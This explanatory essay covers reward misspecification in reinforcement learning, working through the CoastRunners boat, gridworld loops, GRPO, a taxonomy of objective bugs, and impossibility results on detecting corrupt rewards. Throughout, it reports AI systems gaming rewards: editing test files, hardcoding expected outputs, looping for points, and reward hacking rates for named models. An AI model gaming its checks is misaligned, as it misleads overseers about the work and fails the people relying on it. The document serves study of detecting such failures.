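# Which reward bugs a reinforcement learning run can reveal by itself, and which need outside judgement

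## How a reinforcement learning run works and how its objective goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries something, a program gives the attempt a score (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to teach simulated robots to walk, to build game-playing programs and to make language models better at mathematics and programming.

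The designers of a reinforcement learning run write down what earns a high score, but what they write often differs from what they want, and the training algorithm works only from what they wrote. Some of these mistakes show up in the metrics logged during training. Others leave the metrics looking normal, and someone who knows what the designers wanted has to look at the behaviour itself to find them.

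### Policies, episodes and updates

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a function that takes in what the system can observe and gives a probability for each action it could take next. Nowadays this function is nearly always a neural network. Researchers often call a policy acting in its environment an "agent". *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper that presents a set of small test environments, uses the standard formal framework. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each pair of state and action. At each time step, the agent observes the state and takes an action, the environment moves to its next state, and the agent receives a reward. In the gridworlds, the state is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, the actions are left,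 right, up and down, and the agent loses one point at each step.

An episode is one attempt from start to finish, after which the simulator resets. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, sometimes with later rewards counting for slightly less. A rollout records the observations, the actions or text, and the reward from one attempt. For a language model, the episode usually starts with a prompt, each action is the next fragment of text, and a single reward comes at the end. A run is the process of training a policy once under a fixed reward and configuration, including everything logged along the way.

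Algorithms differ in how they turn rewards into changes to the network. One common choice for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used open-source implementation, sets out its steps. The program samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It then computes an advantage for each answer $i$ from its reward $r_i$ and the rewards $r$ of the whole group:

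$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm changes the network's weights to make the first two answers slightly more probable and the other two slightly less probable. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

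An answer's content affects this calculation only through its score. If one of the two successful answers solved the problem and the other tricked the scoring program, both have the same advantage, so training reinforces the trick along with the solution.

### Where the reward comes from

In a simulator, the reward is usually code that a person wrote by hand. The simulator has exact positions, speeds and collisions, so the programmer can write a formula that uses them. The formula is often a weighted sum of components, which might, for example, add reward for forward motion and subtract it for energy use and falling over.

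For language models, much of the reward comes from automatic tests. An example configuration in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* combines two rule-based scores, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format. In programming tasks, the test is typically a suite of small programs that run the model's code and compare its output with the expected one. A model can pass such tests without solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a programming environment in which a model can easily do this by writing the expected outputs straight into its code or by editing the test files.

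Where no program can check the answer, developers use a learned reward model (a network trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer) or an AI judge (a language or vision-language model that reads and assesses rollouts). These go wrong in stranger ways than programmed checks do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score answers that mentioned such creatures higher than similar answers that did not, although nobody had written code to reward those mentions. The policy learned to mention the creatures, and the habit spread when OpenAI trained newer models on the policy's outputs.

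The written reward is the score the run computes, whichever of these sources it comes from. The intended objective is what the designers want the system to do, even if no one has put it into words. An objective bug is any fault that makes the reward the run optimises differ from the intended objective.

### What a run logs

Throughout a run, the training software records numbers called in-run metrics, which engineers watch as curves. The list below draws on Hugging Face's trainer and on *Training Metrics*, a manual page for RLinf, a package that also trains policies in simulators.

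| Number | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reward | Average score of the latest batch of attempts |
| Reward components | Average of each separate scoring function, before the software adds them up |
| Reward spread | How much scores vary, and for what share of prompts all answers score alike |
| Return | Total reward over an episode |
| Loss | The quantity that the algorithm tries to lower at each update |
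| Entropy | How evenly the policy spreads its probabilities; near zero, it almost always makes the same choice |
| KL divergence | How far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model |
| Length | Steps in an episode or text fragments in an answer, and the share of answers that hit the length limit |

The loss is the metric most likely to mislead a newcomer. In ordinary machine learning, a falling loss means better predictions. In GRPO, the advantages within a group cancel out, so the loss stays near zero almost regardless of what the policy is learning, apart from the effects of answer length and any KL penalty. KL divergence may not be logged at all, because Hugging Face's software sets the KL penalty to zero by default and logs the divergence only when the penalty is switched on.

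RLinf also logs a success rate and recommends it as the most accurate measure of how well the policy does the task. This is sound advice when the simulator determines success separately from the reward. In the RLinf set-up discussed here, though, the reward is 1 on success and 0 on every other step, so both numbers depend on the same check, and an error in that check would make both wrong.

### The boat race

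A well-known example of a faulty objective comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training an agent on the game's score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored higher than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players.

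OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal benchmark of racing performance. The agent succeeded on that benchmark. A plot of such a score over training time climbs past human level, just as it would for a very good racing agent. The episode length might have looked odd, since the boat never needed to cross the finishing line, but only someone who already knew that races are supposed to end would recognize a long episode as a sign of a problem.

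Leike and colleagues rebuilt the case as a gridworld small enough to work through by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and four of the cells carry arrows pointing clockwise. Entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow earns 3 points, and every step costs 1. A full lap takes eight steps and earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per step. Stepping off an arrow cell and back on takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, which is also half a point per step. Racing and shuffling back and forth therefore earn the same written reward per step. The designers also gave the gridworld a second score, hidden from the agent, that counts clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement, so shuffling scores zero. Both learning algorithms they tried earned high reward while shuffling back and forth.

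A policy trained on the arrow reward alone easily finds the shuffle exploit by itself. For this reason, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which needed ten well-behaved boat-race policies to start from, trained them on the hidden score.

Language models do this as well. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworld into text and trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the arrow reward. Before training, the models did badly on both scores. Training raised the observed reward of the two largest to about +22, but their hidden score ended near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a different and much larger model, drove proper laps without any training on the task and averaged 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden score. It therefore differed from the two trained models by only about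 two points on the reward that a run would log, despite a gap of nearly fifty on the score that the designers cared about. GPT-5-mini, also without training on the task, got stuck in the two-cell loop in one recorded episode and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

### Reward hacking, and how common it is

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the written reward while failing the intended objective. The boat and a model that edits its own tests are both examples. The definition does not depend on the system's motives. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly treats a measurement of an AI model as invalid when the model violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model itself intended. An objective bug does not always lead to reward hacking, because a policy can go a whole run without finding the loophole. A less capable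 policy may also fail to exploit a bug that a better one would.

Leike and colleagues want agents to follow the intent of an objective, because designers will specify it wrongly. They accept that such problems can seem unfair to the agent, which in the boat race gets no signal that shuffling is a worse way to earn points than racing. They also point out a difference that matters for finding bugs. An agent that copes badly with a changed environment loses reward, so training pushes it to improve, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to correct it.

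Current models still hack rewards, at widely varying rates. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that launched a public tracker of AI hazards on 1 December, reported the lowest rates for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, between 0.7% and 9.5%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also depend heavily on the task. Rogero cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, attempted to hack in about 80% of its tries at one set of programming tasks. The review calls the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Two of the studies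 it covers found that they generally do, each with one developer's models as an exception, and a third found the opposite. All these figures come from finished models on chosen tests, so they are weak evidence of how often a reward is wrong during training, when developers may still catch and fix the bug.

### The working cycle

Developers write a reward, train a policy on it, inspect the result, then revise the reward and train again. In the gridworld boat race, a sensible revision would subtract 3 points whenever the agent leaves an arrow cell against the arrow. Each shuffle back and forth would then lose 2 points, while a lap would still earn 4. With a large language model, revising the reward can mean stopping the run, reading the answers that have recently started to score well, fixing the tests that let them through and restarting from an earlier copy of the model.

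Programs already do much of this work, and language models can now draft and revise the reward code, but noticing that the reward is wrong is harder to automate. When OpenAI chose the CoastRunners score as a reward, a program could have confirmed that the score was being read correctly, which it was. During training, a program tracking the score would have recorded a rise. At inspection, a program comparing the agent's score with human players' scores would have passed the agent. A lap counter would have caught the problem, but a designer who thought of counting laps could have put them into the reward in the first place. A person watching the boat burn in its lagoon could see the problem without having thought of laps beforehand.

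The step at which a program can detect that the reward is wrong depends on the bug, and so does how much of the intended objective someone has to give the program first. It therefore helps to sort objective bugs by the information needed to find them.

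## Four kinds of objective bug, sorted by what it takes to find them

A detector here means anyone or anything that looks for objective bugs, such as a program that monitors a curve, an engineer reading logs, or an AI judge. Which bugs it can find depends on the information it has access to. The table lists four levels of access, each including all those above it.

| Access | What the detector sees |
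|---|---|
| Metrics | The in-run metrics |
| Rollouts | Also the recorded attempts |
| Specification | Also the reward code, the configuration, any checks that programmers have already written, and the written description of the task |
| Purpose | Also fresh judgement from someone who knows what the system is for |

A detector works inside the run if it uses only metrics, rollout or specification access, because all the information it needs is already on file. If it needs purpose access, it works outside the run, because someone has to supply information that isn't in the files. The amount of work involved doesn't affect this classification, so an engineer who spends a week comparing rollouts with the written task is still working inside the run. A program that sends the customer a single question about what they want is working outside it.

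### One robot, four bugs

Suppose a company trains a simulated robot to carry a box from a shelf to a packing table. The written task is to set the box down on the table with the label facing up. The reward code gives 10 points when the box comes to rest on the table, and the configuration file sets a penalty of 0.01 points per time step. The simulator also includes a program, left over from an earlier project, that counts hard knocks to the box.

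An execution fault occurs when a run does not follow its own specification. Suppose a programmer gets a sign wrong, and the code adds 0.01 points per step to the robot's reward instead of subtracting them. The robot learns to dawdle, and its reward goes up. A program can catch this by comparing the logged reward components with the configuration file, because a component that should always be negative has turned positive. The program needs no information about what the boxes are for. Some execution faults can be found from the metrics alone, since an infinite reward, for example, is wrong under almost any specification.

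With the sign corrected, the robot might learn to throw the box because throwing is faster than carrying. The box comes to rest on the table, so the reward code gives full reward, but the knock counter records a hard landing. This is a breach of an encoded requirement, because a program already checks for this failure but nobody connected it to the reward. To find the bug, a detector has to run the counter on the rollouts, or read the counter's curve if the software already logs it.

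A breach of a stated requirement is harder to catch. Suppose the robot carries the box carefully and then sets it down upside down. The written task rules this out, but no program checks the label, so the metrics don't show the mistake. To find it, the detector needs the rollouts and the sentence about the label, and must understand both well enough to connect them.

Finally, the table may already be covered with packed orders, which the robot sweeps onto the floor to make room before setting its own box down gently, label up. The robot has met every written requirement but breached an unstated one. Nobody wrote that finished orders should stay on the table because it seemed too obvious to mention. Suppose a second company uses the same files for a table covered with empty boxes, which it wants on the floor. Full and empty boxes look alike in the simulator, so both companies' runs produce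 the same metrics and rollouts. A detector inside the run has the same evidence in both cases, so it cannot be right about both companies. Flagging the behaviour as a bug would be right for most warehouses, but only someone who knows the purpose of the task can tell whether it is a bug in a particular case.

### Other ways of sorting

These four categories are not established terminology, and sorting by cause is a common alternative. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates reward hacking that comes from a flawed reward from reward hacking that comes from a too loosely constrained environment, because the first usually calls for a new reward and the second for a repaired environment. It also says that the boundary is fuzzy, as the thrown box shows. The company could fix that bug either by penalizing the robot for knocks or by making the simulated box breakable, and someone looking for the bug does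 not need to choose between the two repairs.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses Ortega and Maini's distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. A written task description is usually closer to the intention than the code is, but still incomplete. A requirement is stated if it appears in that description and unstated if it doesn't.

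Software testers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s. They call any procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) surveys oracles that rely on general knowledge (a crash is nearly always an error), oracles that come from a formal specification, and oracles derived from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Where none of these is adequate, a human tester has to judge from informal expectations and norms. The survey classifies 694 publications from 1978 to 2012, of which 317 dealt with formal specifications and only 56 with what to do when no automatic oracle exists.

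Their definitions carry over quite well to rewards. Let $D$ be an oracle and $G$ the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. $D$ is sound if everything it accepts is correct, or $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, or $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. If we treat a high reward as acceptance, reward hacking occurs when a policy finds behaviour that an unsound reward wrongly accepts. Outside trivial cases, nobody has $G$. Barr and colleagues add that even crashes are not always errors, since some systems exist to find crashes, so even the most general oracle depends a little on what the system is for.

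### How much test suites leave out

For programming tasks, researchers have measured the gap between encoded and stated requirements. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, start from three sets of behaviour: what the official tests check, $\mathcal{B}(T_0)$, what the prompt requires, $\mathcal{B}(P)$, and what a reference solution does, $\mathcal{B}(G)$. In a well-made task these are nested:

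$$\mathcal{B}(T_0) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

Any behaviour of the reference solution that the official tests don't check is stated in the prompt, implied by it, or incidental. A submission must include stated behaviour and may ignore incidental behaviour. It is harder to decide whether a submission must include implied behaviour, because what a prompt implies depends on the reader's background knowledge.

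Their system uses one AI agent to list the prompt's requirements, examine a submission that passed the official tests, and write a new test for each suspected breach. It keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it. A second agent throws out tests for behaviour the prompt does not require. The system found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing submissions by models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 broke a requirement. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, although SWE-Marathon had only 28 passing submissions. Yao and colleagues studied benchmarks, not training runs, but developers use the same sort of test suite as a reward.

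The study also shows that an agent finds many more faulty submissions when it can inspect some rollouts. On three of the benchmarks, an agent first wrote extra tests after reading only the prompt, the existing tests and the reference solution. Those tests caught only 13.4% of the faulty submissions that the full audit had found. The figure rose to 72.4% when the agent also audited up to three sampled submissions per task and the system reran the resulting tests on all the others. The full audit confirmed only about half of the submissions this second method rejected, which Yao and colleagues attribute mainly to vague prompts.

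The method needs a reference solution to confirm that a new test's requirements are reasonable. The company with the delivery robot does not have one.

### Evaluation blindness

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, offers a formal vocabulary for failures that leave the numbers looking healthy. A measurement is evaluation-blind to a failure if its value is indistinguishable from that of a healthy system while the system is failing, and no other signal in use gives the failure away. Write $s$ for the state of the system, $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of measurements that someone has installed, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ok}}^{M_i}$ for the distribution of values that measurement $M_i$ gives when nothing is wrong. The detectability predicate is

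$$\delta(s, \mathcal{M}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } M_i \in \mathcal{M} \text{ has } M_i(s) \notin \mathcal{D}_{\text{ok}}^{M_i} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and a failure is evaluation-blind when $\delta = 0$.

Bajaj then asks whether better monitoring would reveal the fault. Let $\mathcal{M}^*$ contain every measurement computable from the available signals. The blindness is incidental if $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}) = 0$ but $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}^*) = 1$, so a suitable monitor was possible but nobody installed it. It is structural if $\delta(s, \mathcal{M}^*) = 0$, so no function of the available signals could show the fault. Adding a monitor can fix incidental blindness, but structural blindness requires a new source of information, such as asking people which outputs they prefer. If the robot's engineers log only reward and episode length, they are incidentally blind to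 the upside-down box, because a program could look for the label in the recorded images.

The split is less firm than it looks, as Bajaj's main example shows. A bug in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, corrupted the updates to the policy while loss and reward looked normal. Bajaj calls this blindness structural because no measurement made during training could have exposed the bug without comparison against an external specification. Yet a contributor found it by making that comparison. Bajaj also lists an audit of certain probability ratios as a way to detect it, and the training program has the probabilities needed to compute those ratios. A detector that sees only the usual curves would miss the bug, but one that can read the code and the published formula could find it by comparing them. The bug's classification therefore depends on what $\mathcal{M}^*$ includes, which the definition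 does not specify.

Another of Bajaj's cases, mode collapse, raises the same problem. In mode collapse, a policy settles on a narrow range of outputs that score well. Bajaj says that a standard set of measurements (loss, reward and benchmark scores) doesn't reveal this. But many runs also log entropy, and in those the collapse might be visible with access to the metrics alone.

A deeper difficulty is that the predicate relies on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ok}}$, the record of healthy values, and so assumes that someone already knows which values are healthy. For an unstated requirement, that knowledge is missing. In the example of the robot that swept orders onto the floor, a program could easily count the boxes on the floor from the rollouts, so $\mathcal{M}^*$ contains a suitable measurement. But the count alone can't reveal the bug, because a high count is a warning sign for the company that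 wants its orders on the table and healthy for the company that wants the table cleared. Developers face a practical version of this problem whenever they train on a new reward, because they have no earlier healthy runs to compare with.

Showing that blindness is structural also takes a proof, because the claim covers every possible function of the signals. One such proof shows that data on reward are compatible with many different true rewards. If a search has merely failed, someone may still find a function that works. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found such a function for a type of reward hacking that the usual curves miss. They trained models on rewards from an AI judge that checked each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. When the judge was weak, its scores kept rising almost to the end of training,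 while scores from a panel of three stronger judges levelled off much earlier.

Their new signal, the self-internalization gap, needs no judge. At intervals during training, the researchers gave the policy the rubric and sampled ten answers to each prompt. They then calculated how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. A small gap means that the policy already answers much as it would with the rubric. Within each run, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's peak, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop training.

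The signal helped with rubric criteria that the weak judge had misapplied, but it did not reveal problems with qualities the rubric left out. With a stronger judge, the signal kept improving to the end of training, yet judges who assessed the answers without a rubric preferred the original model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

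Bajaj, an independent researcher, proposed this framework alone, and it is not settled theory. Its two terms are useful as long as anyone who calls a fault structurally blind also says which signals they mean.

### Tests, AI judges and requirements that someone writes down later

A unit test (a small program that checks one piece of behaviour) counts as inside the run if it existed before the search for the bug began. Someone used judgement to write it, but it runs without any further judgement. If an engineer sees the robot sweep orders onto the floor and then writes a test for it, the discovery came from outside the run, but the test counts as inside every later run.

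An AI judge is harder to classify. If it compares rollouts with the written task, it does the same check as an engineer with access to the specification, only faster. It can then detect breaches of stated requirements without a person, to the extent that it is accurate. But a language model also has broad general knowledge about what people want, so it might well flag the orders on the floor even though the files don't mention them. That would be an informed guess based on warehouses in general. It adds no information about this warehouse, so the judge is still inside the run. The judge would wrongly flag the same thing for the company that wanted its table cleared.

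Such guesses can recover much of what people leave unstated. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 records of people working with programming agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself. In the paper's example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. An agent that reads the logs can infer that each order should be charged only once, even though nobody wrote that down.

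Models often fail to do so. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the instruction covered at most two of five requirements and the rest could be discovered from the project. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they had the full specification. The models were doing the work rather than judging it, and the tasks contained only requirements that the evidence could settle, so they do not measure how a model would handle the other 48% of later additions.

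A bug changes kind when someone writes down the missing requirement. The robot's behaviour stays the same, but a sentence about leaving other boxes alone turns an unstated requirement into a stated one, and a program that counts boxes on the floor turns it into an encoded one. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) did this for 205 scenarios in *Implicit Intelligence*. In one, a user asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space and assumes it will spare files without backups. The researchers turned expectations like this into pass conditions, such as checking the backup status before deleting anything. A language model could then grade the assistants' actions, with high agreement with human graders. The best assistant met every condition in only 48.3% of scenarios, though the researchers had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed. Before the model could grade anything,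 people had to agree on what users expect, so two experts reviewed each scenario.

*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the gap. GPT-5.6-Sol tried to turn 50 incomplete descriptions of research ideas into specifications ready to implement. Human annotators judged 14% of the results ready, compared with 98% when the model also received a note identifying the gap and supplying the missing detail.

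Sometimes an evaluator checks for a requirement that is missing from the specification. In an example from *Relic* (2026), the public specification asks for support for JSON and CSV files, but the evaluator also requires YAML. *Relic* considers it fair to hide particular test cases but not requirements. A detector with access to the specification can find this mismatch but cannot determine whether the specification or the evaluator is wrong. If the designers want YAML, the reward is right and the specification should mention it. Otherwise, the reward penalises good work, and the policy will learn to support an unwanted format.

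Each requirement that developers encode lets a run reveal another class of bugs by itself. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that developers cannot encode every requirement, for the same reasons that nobody can write a complete contract. People do not think of every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and some things are too hard to describe or verify. In one of their examples, a robot that moves boxes across a room ignores a vase that turns up in its path, because its reward covers only boxes. A human carrier whose contract didn't mention vases would walk around it, because courts, employers and ordinary manners supply the missing term. Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix this case. But if the boxes held medical equipment that injured patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, and a robot that arrived late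 because it avoided the vase would have a different objective bug.

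## Why observed reward alone cannot show that the reward is wrong

Two warehouse companies that give a robot the same files get the same logs, even if one wants its table cleared and the other wants its packed orders left alone. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this. Without limits on how a reward can be wrong, a record of states, actions and rewards cannot reveal the true reward, no matter how long the record is or how sophisticated the program that analyses it.

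### True reward, observed reward and regret

The usual framework of states, actions, transitions and rewards is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. Everitt and colleagues extend it to a corrupt reward MDP, in which every state has two rewards. The true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ measures how well state $s$ serves the designers' intentions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The observed reward $\hat{R}(s)$ is the number that reaches the training algorithm. A corruption function $C$ connects them:

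$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

Where the reward is right, $C_s$ returns its input unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ returns 1 in that state whatever the true reward is. The same notation covers software bugs, agents that hijack their own reward channel, and badly chosen rewards such as the boat-race score. Observed reward corresponds to the written reward, and true reward to the intended objective. The framework assumes that one number per state can express what designers want, which is a strong assumption because in practice nobody has those numbers.

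Regret is the true reward that a policy misses by not being the best policy for its world. If $\dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi)$ is the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$ over $t$ steps in world $\mu$, then

$$\text{Reg}(\mu, \pi, t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi') - \dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi)$$

The agent could be in any world in some class $\mathcal{M}$, and it isn't told which. Everitt and colleagues therefore judge a policy by its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret across all the worlds in the class.

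### The mirror world

Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem then holds for every policy $\pi$:

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check{\pi}} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check{\pi}, t)$$

So even the best policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, whose true reward is $\dot{R}^-(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and whose corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The two reversals cancel out:

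$$C^-_s(\dot{R}^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot{R}(s))) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)) = \hat{R}(s)$$

The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds. It chooses its actions from what it has observed, so it behaves identically in both and produces the same histories with the same probabilities. But the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that collects a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world collects $t - G$ in the second.

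Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect in the first world. The policy's regret there is $M - G$. In the mirror, the best possible total is $t - m$, so the policy's regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is half of $M - m$ or more. The worst policy in the first world has regret $M - m$, so applying this argument to the world where $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem.

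Suppose the warehouse robot works at a table that is either cleared or full, and the written reward, which is based on packing speed, is 0.9 per step when the table is cleared and 0.2 when it is full. For the company that wants a clear table, suppose the written reward is also the true reward, so it has no bug. For the company that wants its orders left alone, suppose the true reward is one minus the written reward, which gives 0.1 when the table is cleared and 0.8 when it is full. The table below shows the totals over ten steps.

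| Where the robot spends its ten steps | Logged reward | True reward, company that wants the table cleared | True reward, company that wants orders left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at a cleared table | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| All at a full table | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Five at each | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Training on the written reward leads to the first row, which is ideal for one company but leaves the other 7 points below the best it could have had. Staying at the full table reverses the outcome. With the time split, each company loses 3.5 points, half of the worst possible loss, and the theorem shows that no better guarantee is possible.

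The mirror is only the most damaging of the true rewards that fit the log. If every corruption function is allowed, any true reward is consistent with any log, because $C_s$ can return the observed reward whatever the true reward is.

### Testing the premises

The argument against detection assumes that the detector receives only states, actions and observed rewards, and that it has no information limiting how the reward could be corrupted. Under these assumptions, the detector must give the same result for a sound reward and a faulty one that produces the same log.

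Real runs log entropy, gradients and much else besides reward, but the first premise is not too strict. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that these extra numbers don't help reveal that a reward is wrong. They study language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards from a verifier, such as a test suite, that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Their training record contains every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the model's weights, probabilities and gradients.

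Two runs with the same model, verifier and random choices produce identical records even if the rules for what counts as correct differ. Every accepted answer might be correct under one rule, while some are hacks under the other, but both runs still draw the same prompt, sample the same answer, receive the same verdict and make the same update at every step. Any monitor that reads only the record therefore has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. A training program that uses only this record also cannot guarantee that it will make hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer, because another rule would swap which answers are hacks and which are correct.

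Moya and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that started wrongly but ended correctly. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Anyone who knew the rules could have spotted this by reading a few answers. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because Moya and colleagues say the proofs no longer apply if knowledge of the task rules out the alternatives that the proofs rely on.

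The theorem covers detectors that have access to metrics and rollouts but no knowledge of the task. Its first premise does not hold for a detector that can also read the specification, but this helps only if the specification is enough to tell the possible worlds apart, and the two warehouse companies' files are not enough to do so.

The main objection, which concerns the second premise, is that real corruption is not arbitrary. Designers choose a reward because they expect it to track what they want, so an exactly inverted reward would be unlikely. Everitt and colleagues call their own theorem unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The objection is right about real rewards, but limiting the possible corruptions requires knowledge about the designers and their code, which the log does not contain.

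A more realistic kind of error shows the same thing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a verifier that makes random mistakes, accepting good solutions at one rate (TPR, the true positive rate) and bad ones at another (FPR, the false positive rate). The outcome of training depends on the sign of

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Training eliminates bad solutions when $J$ is positive and makes them dominant when it is negative. Rad and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial noise to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python.

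The equations also imply that an engineer cannot infer the sign of $J$ from the reward curve alone. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of good solutions and 30% of bad ones, and half of the model's solutions are initially good. The average reward starts at 0.55 and climbs towards 0.8 as the bad solutions disappear. Swapping the two rates gives exactly the same reward curve, but this time the good solutions disappear. An engineer who assumes that the verifier is better than chance can tell which case applies, but needs grounds for that assumption other than the reward curve.

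Assuming that the verifier is better than chance is also not enough when its errors are systematic. In the digit experiment, the model first learned from demonstrations that were 30% correct answers, 30% hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and 40% wrong answers that it rejects. The verifier therefore accepted all the correct answers and only three in seven of the wrong ones, which is much better than chance. Training still eliminated the correct answers, because the model could concentrate on the hacks.

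If the errors are random and their rates are known, a training program can correct for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues derive two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). To estimate how often the verifier rejects correct answers, they add an appeals mechanism, which provides information missing from the original verdicts.

### What restores detection

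Everitt and colleagues consider two limiting assumptions that designers might be able to justify. The first is that some states are safe, meaning that the observed reward there is certainly true, as when a robot is back in the lab that built it. The second is that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail even when few states have corrupt rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds with at most two corrupt states, where the agent can move about freely and high rewards are common. An agent that maximises observed reward can still suffer an average regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states, meaning those whose reward might be corrupt. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward does no better. After exploring,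 it settles on one state, but its observations also fit a world where that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Safe states don't help, because visiting one gives the agent no information about the reward in any other state.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, a 2025 paper on a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, finds a similar unavoidable error when only a limited share of rewards is corrupt. Its proof constructs two worlds where the observed rewards are indistinguishable but the correct action values differ by an amount proportional to the square root of that share.

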